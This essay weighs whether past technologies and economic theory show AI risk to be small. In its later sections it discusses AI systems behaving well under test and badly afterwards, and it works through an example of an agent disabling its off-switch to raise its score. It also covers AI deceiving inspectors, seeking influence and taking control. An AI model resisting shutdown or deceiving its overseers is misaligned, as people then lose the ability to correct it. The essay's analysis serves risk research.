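AI has spread faster than its predecessors, measured by number of users. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, a survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The economists who ran the survey compared this with early figures for personal computers and the internet. The row for electric light, from David's 1990 paper, counts homes instead of people, so the comparison is rough.

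| Technology | Time since it went on the market | Use in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electric light | about 18 years | 3 percent of homes |
| Personal computer | 3 years | 20 percent of adults |
| Internet | 2 years | 20 percent of adults |
| Generative AI | 2 years | 40 percent of adults |

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such a count gives the same weight to someone who used a chatbot once a week as to someone who worked at a computer all day. Computers were also expensive, while anyone could use a chatbot for free. The survey implied that people were using generative AI in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, which would raise output per hour by less than 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, measured by intensity of use, AI may well have spread more slowly than the personal computer, but this is a conjecture, because they give no figure for the hours people spent on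 early computers.

Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of factory power about 18 years after the first generating stations, whereas AI had a part in up to 3.5 percent of working hours within two years. The comparison is rough, because an hour in which someone consults a chatbot is not the same as an hour of machine power, but it does not support the idea that AI is spreading more slowly than electricity did. One reason for AI's faster start is that it reaches people through phones and cables they already have, while electricity required new wiring.

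The survey is also more than two years old. AI systems have improved enormously since then, and the figures describe only the beginning.

AI has been adopted rapidly but has so far had modest economic effects. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about this, citing unemployment below 5 percent and average economic growth in the United States. This is roughly what one would expect of a general-purpose technology in its early years. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on whether AI has to be widely used before it can do great harm.

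### Danger without customers

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in 2025 that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so how fast laboratories improve their methods matters little. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a technology can do great harm without being adopted across industry. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later.

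They answer that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power, not the bomb. Nuclear power had local accidents, which led to a strong public reaction. But terrorists and criminals don't confine themselves to civilian products used as intended. Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but rejected the one about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the two arguments had always been separate. They pointed out that attackers can do damage without waiting for organisations to change how they work. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on what they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

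They have some good evidence for this. Programs that find security flaws have been better than any human at parts of the job for years, and anyone can download them. Software companies had better access to their own code than outsiders did, and they used these programs to check it, which became an important part of the defence. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and know how to use them, and governments can make each of these harder.

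But defenders are also slow to adopt new technology. Hospitals, schools and small government offices take years to change how they work, and Kapoor and Narayanan list them among the places that lack protection. The two also think that AI models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. An attacker may therefore get a new capability within months, while a hospital needs years to prepare for it. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Society recovered because those attacks did limited damage. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience but call governments' record so far "underwhelming".

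An AI system with the wrong goals might not need customers either, since it could do damage from inside the company that built it. The reassuring story about the robot and the paperclips assumes that a bad system will misbehave while the stakes are low, but a system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this and regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use AI to help detect deception. They may be right, but then safety depends on how well those methods work, and the history of steam and electricity provides no evidence about that.

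It is also unclear whether AI progress in the laboratory depends on use in the outside world. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, summarises Narayanan's view in their conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She says he thinks that systems such as travel-booking agents have to fail in real use before they can improve, and that people may be reluctant to be guinea pigs. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that an AI with superhuman skill at writing software would have acquired general abilities in the process, and could then learn other work with much less practice. Software is easy to test in a laboratory, so if skill at it carries over to other work, dangerous abilities could arrive well before most firms had adopted the previous generation of AI.

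A critic on LessWrong makes a broader objection in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*. The critic accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. A technology that later broke the pattern could look much like the others in its early years.

### A longer history

Most economists who argue from history start with the Industrial Revolution. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, went back two million years and got a very different forecast. He estimated the total output of the human economy over that time, mostly from population figures, and found that a series of three steady growth rates, which he called modes, described it reasonably well.

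| Mode | When it became the larger part of the economy | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks odd because the change from farming to industry is very gradual in this version of the model. When Hanson wrote in 2000, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he thought it was still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

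The farming economy grew about 246 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times faster than the farming one. If another growth mode arrived with a similar speed-up, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought this change likely within a century, if faster growth is possible at all, and suggested that computers able to replace most human labour might cause it. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

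The forecast depends on how far back one looks. Someone in 1700 who knew only the farming era would have expected output to take about nine centuries to double. The Economist's *The AI boom* points out that the growth that came with steam was unprecedented. Someone who looked only at the last two centuries would expect AI to affect growth much as electricity did, but the whole of human history gives some reason to expect a sharp break from past growth.

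This is a problem for one of Hanson's own reassurances about AI, which relies on people finding its faults early and correcting them. Congress took 45 years to deal properly with steamboat boilers, and in Hanson's illustration it would have about six years to deal with all the problems AI raised. Hanson also dismisses the idea that a single project could suddenly leave everyone else behind, and his growth modes are consistent with that, because the whole economy speeds up together.

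There are good reasons not to take the figures literally. Hanson had only 54 data points, and the earliest come from genetic estimates of the human population. His preferred model contains only two changes of mode, or three counting the growth of animal brains before humans existed. A simpler model fitted the data almost as well and gave doubling times for the next mode from under three weeks to four years. The preferred model also implied that growth should be speeding up by now, but the world economy has grown by roughly 3 to 3.5 percent a year since 2000, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double.

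Earlier attempts to extend such curves have a poor record. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the American historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 three scientists fitted a curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion.

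Growth may not have come in separate modes. In Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Karnofsky considers it undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but he says this could reflect either a new mode or one long acceleration. Either would make the last century's steady growth a poor guide to the distant future.

Economists have also tried to work out whether AI could cause such a break, without relying on ancient population figures. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* sets out the main mechanism. If AI can do people's work, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, and a shortage of workers no longer slows this down. In a simplified form, let

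output = A × K^α,

where K is all capital, including AI, A is a constant, and α measures how much output rises when capital does. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, capital grows at a rate proportional to K^(α − 1). With α exactly 1, growth is steady. If α is slightly more than 1, growth gets faster and faster without limit, and if it is slightly less, growth gradually slows.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on a "knife edge". Most economists would expect α to be below 1, because each extra machine usually adds less than the one before. This is a strong objection to treating explosive growth as the natural result of AI, but it doesn't rule out a temporary burst of growth fast enough to overwhelm governments. It also doesn't answer a more modest argument in the Coefficient Giving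 paper, that because growth has sped up greatly before and nobody fully understands why, we should assign some probability to it happening again.

### The median and the worst case

The history of steam, electricity and computing is good evidence that AI's economic benefits will take longer to arrive than enthusiasts expect. Hanson's longer history weakens that conclusion but doesn't overturn it. However, neither history is about worst cases. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to the others. If AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the median outcome could still be that it spread slowly and did a fair amount of good.

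These technologies did more good than harm on average, but that is no more informative about extinction. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. That was about as bad as a steamboat accident could be, because an exploding boiler can only harm people nearby. Economists also list a technology as general-purpose because people found many uses for it. Nuclear weapons have very few uses and aren't on the list, and if a technology had destroyed civilization soon after its invention, no economists would have been left to add it.

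## How small a risk can a record without catastrophe establish?

No invention has yet caused human extinction, and some people find that reassuring. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the remark and agrees that people have done surprisingly well so far. Suppose that AI is comparable to earlier inventions, which critics dispute, and that there have been 100 major ones. Two simple formulas show how much reassurance a sceptic of AI catastrophe can take from this record.

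### A hundred safe inventions

Zero catastrophes in 100 cases can't mean zero risk, because someone who had seen only one safe invention would get the same answer. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that avoids this:

estimated risk = (catastrophes + 1) / (cases + 2).

For 100 inventions and no catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/102, or about 1 percent. The rule in effect adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary safe invention to the record. Laplace derived it by assuming that, before anyone has seen a case, every level of risk from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Each safe case then makes the high levels less likely, and 1/102 is the average of all the levels, weighted by how well each fits the record.

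The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on a risk, not a best guess. Doctors use it, for example, when nobody in a drug trial has had a serious side effect. If every invention carries the same risk p, the chance that 100 inventions are all safe is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 percent, which is the upper limit for 100 cases. For any large number of cases, the limit is about 3 divided by that number. Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper bound because a higher risk would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

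| Risk from each invention | Chance that 100 in a row are safe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 37 percent |
| 3 in 100 | 5 percent |
| 10 in 100 | 0.003 percent |

A clean record therefore practically rules out an average risk of 10 percent. But the record would not be very surprising if each invention had carried a 1 percent risk, and it would be almost as likely at a risk of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 10,000. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe inventions, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

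One percent is far too high for an ordinary invention. Laplace's assumption implies that the first invention had an even chance of killing everyone. Suppose someone instead starts with an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and holds it as firmly as if it rested on about a thousand earlier cases. A hundred safe inventions would lower that estimate only to 1 in 1,100. Nearly all their confidence would come from knowing what looms and telephones can do, which is the inside view that the argument from history was supposed to replace. Laplace himself, after using his rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, added that they were far better for anyone who knew why it rises.

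Both formulas also assume that the cases are alike and independent. Suppose that 98 of the 100 inventions carried no risk and the other two carried a risk of 20 percent each. There would still be a 64 percent chance of no catastrophe. Someone who knew only the totals would then put the risk from the next invention at about 1 percent, when it was either zero or 20 percent.

The inventions are probably not independent tests, because they build on one another. The dynamo, the electric light and the electric motor could count as three cases or as one. If the 100 inventions amount to only 20 separate tests, Laplace's estimate rises to 4.5 percent and the upper bound to about 14 percent. Some of the tests are also unfinished, since nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe.

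### Two hundred thousand years

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes, disease and all other natural causes, including any that nobody has thought of. Their reasoning resembles the rule of three, with years in place of inventions. If the risk of extinction is μ each year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

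*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with an annual extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 would have a one in ten chance of surviving 200,000 years, and at an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 the chance would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 figure becomes 1 in 870,000.

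Evidence from other species is consistent with this. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even the highest cited estimate for mammals implies that a typical species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. Very large volcanic eruptions do seem too frequent for so low a risk. By a recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once every 17,000 years. But the worst eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Sumatra some 74,000 years ago, may not have come close to killing everyone. People in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

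An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is roughly 1 in 900 per century. That figure would give sceptics a strong case if it applied to AI, but it covers only dangers that have stayed the same or diminished since prehistory. People have survived volcanoes for 200,000 years, whereas they have lived with capable AI systems for only a few. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their result does not apply to nuclear weapons or other modern dangers, and they include AI among the technologies whose risks people should be cautious about dismissing.

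They illustrate the difference with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the annual risk of 1 in 14,000 that they consider almost impossible from natural causes. The record since the first atomic test is too short to establish that the risk is low. For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, Laplace's rule gives an annual extinction risk of 1.2 percent, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of almost 4 percent. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the reasons for believing it is lower must come from something other than this record.

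The figures for natural risks are more useful for old dangers that technology makes worse than for AI, which has no natural rate to start from. For example, a claim that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year implies that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

### What survivors can know

However dangerous past inventions were, anyone alive to count them will find that none killed everybody. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security for the same reason. Even if cosmic disasters typically destroyed all life in a region of space every 10,000 years, observers would exist only in regions that happened to escape.

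They get around this problem by considering when the Earth formed as well as its survival. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster was likely to have struck. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They calculate from this that a planet like ours suffers at most about one such disaster in a billion years. The limit also covers disasters caused by particle accelerators, because similar collisions happen far more often in nature, but they say it does not generally apply to other disasters people cause.

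The idea that survivors underestimate danger became known as the "anthropic shadow", after a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already pointed out that people may expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow but can't expect to find traces of a past one that would have prevented their existence.

To illustrate the effect, suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given period, and nine in ten eruptions kill everyone. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 have one but survive. Only one in eleven of these 550 planets has had an eruption, so survivors who relied on their own history would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. If every eruption killed everyone, all the survivors would have a clean record. If inventions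 are like these eruptions, a clean record seems to show nothing about how dangerous they are.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this ignores the evidence from long survival, which is much more likely where the danger is low. On planets like those in the example, only about one population in 156,000 would last twenty periods. If the chance of an eruption were one in eleven, about 18 percent would last that long. People who have survived twenty periods and found few eruptions therefore have good reason to think that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so survivors can estimate the risk from their own history much as they would estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses.

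Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's past. Her existence never depended on what happened here, so she can treat the absence of fatal eruptions as ordinary evidence that they are rare. People on Earth have essentially the same facts, and he sees no reason for them to conclude otherwise.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survivors can learn about a risk from having survived it. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000. The survivor therefore has reason to keep the same gun, whereas the choice would not matter if surviving taught the player nothing.

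The post allows that the anthropic shadow could be real if there are a great many inhabited planets and people should think of themselves as randomly drawn from observers at the same point in their planet's history, but it calls that choice of group arbitrary. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the idea, arguing that the main objections to it fail and that, if the Earth has stayed habitable by luck, a fairly small human disturbance could make it uninhabitable.

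Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether human survival had biased their figures. If early humans became capable of science through a single chance development, correcting for the bias would less than double their upper limits. The bias could be severe only if that capability almost always took close to 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

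Thomas has the better argument, and it helps the sceptic because it implies that a clean record is evidence of safety. But after only 100 safe inventions, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is still quite plausible.

### The rock

Past success also may not show that someone can recognize danger. Alexander (2022), in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, describes a security guard at a shop that almost never gets robbed. Every noise the guard hears turns out to be the wind, so eventually the guard stops checking. Ignoring the noises works 99.9 percent of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often, and neither would help on the night of a robbery.

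In another of his stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes warn the queen that the lava looks strange. Others secretly consult a rock with the words "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the people who were confidently right, so after 500 years all her advisers consult the rock. Then the volcano erupts. The advisers' long success was not remarkable, because such a volcano has a 61 percent chance of staying quiet for 500 years.

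Alexander worries most about false confidence. Someone who already knows that eruptions are rare may become even surer of safety after several experts say that all is well. But if the experts relied on the same rarity, their agreement adds no evidence. Similarly, if an economist, a historian and a journalist all reject the danger of AI because earlier warnings failed, their three opinions amount to one piece of evidence.

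Nielsen tells of a real expert in a similar position, Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War. Speaking as an expert in explosives, Leahy said that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but experience with ordinary explosives was no guide to nuclear fission. Nielsen suspects that many economists are unmoved by extinction risk because they have little feeling for how much power may be hidden in the physical world. He adds that physicists often have equally poor intuitions about economics.

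*Rock is Strong*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, defends the rock. He thinks a good forecaster should keep one on the desk as a reminder that most dramatic predictions fail, but still pay attention if something starts smashing. He also doubts that many real rules are right 99.9 percent of the time. False alarms also cost money. If a hurricane warning means only a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, a port that cancels its voyages after every warning may lose more than the storms would destroy.

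Mowshowitz says the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for something that could kill everyone, such as unsafe AI. How often people check also matters. A former lifeguard commented under his post that a swimmer was in trouble in perhaps one of every 100,000 checks. A lifeguard who was right 99.9 percent of the time could have missed every swimmer in trouble.

### Staking everything

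Alexander argued in a 2023 post, *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, that even if past risks were worth taking, the next one may not be. The title refers to a gambling rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956.

Suppose that a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, and a casino will double any stake on heads. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest average winnings. After ten tosses the average gambler has about 58 times the original sum. But this average comes entirely from the 5.6 percent who win all ten tosses and end up with 1,024 times what they started with. Everyone else has nothing. Kelly's rule is to bet the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays even money,

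share to bet = 2 × chance of winning − 1.

Here the share is one half, and the money typically grows by about 14 percent per toss. A better chance of winning justifies a bigger stake, but never the whole sum unless winning is certain.

Alexander accepts that technology has mostly been a good bet. But when people lost, they usually had enough left to recover, which they couldn't do if they built something that destroyed the world. Taking such risks repeatedly is much more dangerous than taking one. A civilization that accepts a 1 percent chance of extinction 100 times has a 37 percent chance of surviving, and one that does so 500 times has less than a 1 percent chance.

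Kelly's rule gives good advice about habits but is too strict to settle a particular case. Taken literally, it forbids even a tiny chance of extinction, whatever the benefit, because under it, losing everything counts as infinitely bad. It also assumes that a gambler who doesn't bet can keep the money safe, whereas Cowen argues that nobody can stand still. If AI lowered the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic by more than it added, refusing it would be more dangerous. The choice then depends on an estimate of the total risk with and without AI, which neither Kelly's rule nor the record of past inventions can provide. But a gambler can usually make a smaller bet, and an AI company can do the same by testing a system in isolation before giving it access to the outside world.

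### The burden on both sides

Sceptics can fairly reply that an upper bound of 3 percent, though not very reassuring, is still far below the estimates of many people who fear AI. Raising an estimate of the risk from 1 percent to 30 percent requires evidence about 42 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Reaching the same estimate from 1 in 1,000 requires evidence more than 400 times as likely. Extinction is also hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species*, a scientific review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in all the environments where people live, and overcome their ability to learn and respond.

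Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, agrees that asking for a detailed argument is reasonable. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, they explained which materials might work and why. Nielsen thinks this is harder with AI that is much more capable than people, because if a person can describe a path to disaster in detail, discovering it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. This difficulty may explain why the evidence is missing, but it isn't evidence of the risk.

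The record of 100 inventions can't support a figure like one in a million, so people who claim that the risk is negligible also need an argument about AI itself. A 1 percent chance of extinction is not negligible, since with more than eight billion people alive, it is equivalent, on average, to over 80 million deaths.

The sceptics also reply that acting on every small chance of ruin would have blocked most progress. That would be true if a track record were the only way to show that an invention was safe, because nobody could have produced three million safe inventions before building a steam engine. But people can also rule out a danger by understanding how something works, as they can with steam boilers, railways and electric light. A rule that applied only where informed people could describe a plausible route to extinction would have affected very few inventions.

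Such a rule needn't stop the remaining ones either. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They had no base rate because there had been no earlier nuclear explosions, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, concluded that it could not, and went ahead with the test.

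## Does AI differ because it acts for itself?

The wartime physicists could rely on their calculation because an atomic bomb behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. People who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that this will be true of AI agents, and they think this makes the record of earlier machines a poor guide to AI. Economists have a serious answer, because they have spent decades studying agents with goals of their own, such as employees.

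### The reply in steps

The critics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier technologies had no goals. They were useful only when somebody used them, and when they failed they did nothing to prevent a repair.
2. Their failures were mostly local, so people could correct them by trial and error.
3. An AI agent chooses its actions for their effect on a goal.
4. Correction often gets in the way of a goal, so an agent may have a reason to resist or evade it.
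5. Agents may come to outmatch the people who correct them.

*Conclusion:* the conditions behind the good record of earlier technologies may not hold for AI.

Earlier technologies have also done harm with nobody controlling them. Dams have burst, and in 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet by itself and crippled thousands of computers. Critics fear that an AI agent, unlike a dam, could hide its defects from inspectors and, unlike the worm, could change its methods once people had found a way to stop it.

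An agent could resist correction without hatred or a fear of death. Suppose it scores one point for finishing a job and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operator will switch it off first. Its average score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. Programmers could give it points for being switched off, but with too few points it would still disable the switch, and with too many it would score higher by provoking the operator into using it. This is also a reply to Andreessen, who dismisses the danger because AI has no desires. A chess program defends its king without having desires in the ordinary sense.

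Developers train today's agents on human writing, and then to follow instructions and accept correction, so these agents are not simple score-maximisers. The arithmetic therefore describes a pressure that training has to overcome, but can't be used to predict whether it will.

People made this argument decades before the technology existed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should eventually expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, called an "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Steve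 Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, and Nick Bostrom developed this at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell illustrates self-protection with a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slower route to catastrophe in 2019. Hanson (2019) quotes him in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* and disagrees. Christiano points out that someone can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because the results of that help are hard to measure and take years to appear. He expects AI to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Companies would raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints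 while giving people a false sense of security. Some systems would also come to seek influence, since it helps with almost any task. Eventually, so many automated systems might fail together that people could not recover.

If Christiano is right, trial and error may not protect people in the way economists expect. Trial and error worked on steamboats because boiler explosions were obvious. But an AI agent that learns by trial and error to satisfy its inspectors may only get better at looking safe.

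### Hanson's answer

Hanson compares AIs to both labourers and machines. In his Quillette essay, he declines to guess when they might turn from powerful tools into conscious agents, because he says this "won't much affect my analysis". This will startle anyone who thinks that change is the whole problem. Hanson's reason is that employers have never been able to treat workers as tools. They hire people who would often rather be doing something else, who know things their employers don't, and who sometimes steal. Most businesses survive this because of competition, law and monitoring, and Hanson expects these to work on AIs too.

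Hanson thinks competition protects people even from those who are much better than they are at some skill. Teams of advertisers and video-game designers have known for decades how to get round an individual's judgement. He thinks people are protected, if at all, by hearing from many rival persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them, and he would have them do the same with AIs. He grants that an AI might behave well in ordinary situations, act strangely in unusual ones and deceive people when it could get away with it. But he says this is true of humans too, which is why employers test for it and watch more closely when conditions change quickly. He also expects AIs to think roughly as people do, because their makers will design them to fill jobs that people have now.

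The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson draws this conclusion too quickly, because an AI may fit into a human job without having human values, much as a good spy fits into an embassy. Courts can punish thieves because the police are stronger than the thieves, and Carlsmith also objects that Hanson assumes laws and social pressure will go on protecting people even if AIs hold most of the hard power.

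A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on this point. Clever people could band together and rob everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from becoming one. AIs might be just as divided, and people could then use some of them to restrain others. This is a good reply to scenarios in which all AIs act as one. But it requires at least some AIs to side reliably with humans, and getting them to do so is the original problem.

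Liability, the legal part of the answer, makes companies careful by threatening them with damages, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more. Compulsory insurance, which Hanson suggests, would help up to the point where insurers went bankrupt too. It is also not always obvious who should pay. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, analyse the liability that arises when people delegate work to agents built on large language models, using the same theory of employers and employees as Hanson.

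### Principals and agents

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever does it the agent. When an owner hires a manager to run a shop, the owner is the principal and the manager is the agent. Suppose the shop brings in £1,000 in a good week and nothing in a bad one. Four weeks in five are good if the manager works hard, but only two in five if the manager is lazy. The manager would work hard for an extra £100 a week, but not for less.

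If the owner could see whether the manager was working, paying £100 a week would be enough. But the owner sees only the takings, so the best plan is to pay a £250 bonus after good weeks. A hard-working manager then gets £200 a week on average, or £100 after subtracting the cost of the effort, and a lazy one also gets £100 on average. With any smaller bonus, the manager would do better by being lazy.

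| | Owner can see the manager's effort | Owner sees only the takings |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's average weekly pay | £100 | £200 |
| Cost of the manager's effort | £100 | £100 |
| Agency rent | £0 | £100 |
| Owner's average weekly profit | £700 | £600 |

The extra £100 is an "agency rent", which the manager earns because the owner can't see how hard the manager works. Its size depends on how much the owner can learn about that from the takings. If a lazy manager had a good week only one time in five, laziness would be easier to detect, and the rent would fall to about £33. In either case the owner does better by hiring a manager than by leaving the shop shut.

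This calculation doesn't include the manager's intelligence, a point Hanson relies on in his reply to Christiano. He takes Christiano to be claiming that as AIs become more capable, their agency rents will grow until people are worse off than if they had never used AI, and he says that nothing he knows of in a very large literature supports this. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when the agent can hide more information and actions, when results depend more on luck, when good substitutes for the agent are scarce and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that it gets harder when the agent is smarter. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents are still modest. Hanson therefore thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who says that AI is different.

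He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that cleverer agents would leave such a child worse off.

### Does a smarter agent cost more?

The young monarch was a risky example, because real monarchs have lost power to their regents and officials. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, cites Edward V of England, who was twelve when his uncle and official protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. He also cites the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the regent Cixi put under house arrest, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study managers and contractors in countries where courts work. Agents there behave moderately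 because someone would stop them if they didn't, and Hanson's conclusion depends on those restraints continuing.

Armstrong's list of deposed child rulers has the same fault as a list of failed alarms, because Armstrong went looking for examples. A reader objected that the useful comparison is whether advisers overthrew child rulers more often than adult ones, which nobody in the discussion had counted. If advisers did not, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser may matter less than Armstrong thinks.

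But the examples do show that the standard models leave out some of what an agent could do. The shop manager can only work or be lazy. If the manager finds a way to sell the shop and disappear with £200,000, the £250 bonus makes no difference, and the owner would have been better off hiring nobody. Most models exclude this by assuming that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that a court will enforce the contract. A more intelligent agent is dangerous mainly because it may find options the principal never thought of, and a model that lists all the options at the start can't represent that.

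Most models also assume that the principal and the agent reason about equally well, and very few make the principal the weaker reasoner. If every agent in the literature already reasons perfectly, economists can't have tested what happens as agents get smarter, so their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. Hanson can fairly reply that the theory describes real firms reasonably well despite its simplifications, and that critics could build models with smarter agents and weaker principals if they think the results would differ.

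However, several of the difficulties Hanson lists may apply to AI. Developers can't easily tell what an AI system is doing internally, and identical copies of a system could coordinate more easily than strangers. But copying also makes substitutes plentiful, which should drive rents down. Hanson's list doesn't show which effect is larger, though economists could study this.

Hanson claims that people would usually do better with smarter agents, and they probably would, but the worst agent could still cause a disaster even if the average one did not. If there were 1,000 very powerful agents, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of a disastrous betrayal, the chance of at least one betrayal would be 63 percent.

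Hanson and Christiano were arguing partly at cross purposes. Hanson told the research group AI Impacts in 2019 (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that Christiano had denied claiming that agency problems would get worse and had said he was worried about who would end up with the wealth. This baffled Hanson, who had thought the whole argument was about agency problems. But disaster could still follow even if agency rents stayed ordinary. A palace guard could draw a normal wage for ten years and then join a coup without ever having earned an unusual rent. Principal–agent theory measures the principal's losses from delegation while the agent is doing the job, and doesn't cover what the agent later does with the savings.

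The theory is still useful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. Human employees fill the gaps with common sense and shared norms, and courts supply terms that both sides left unstated. An AI system with a badly specified goal has the same gaps but may have nothing to fill them with. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers have given new names, such as an agent secretly pursuing its own goals. It also cites evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people. Economists may well have the right tools for studying AI agents, but they could still find the results alarming.

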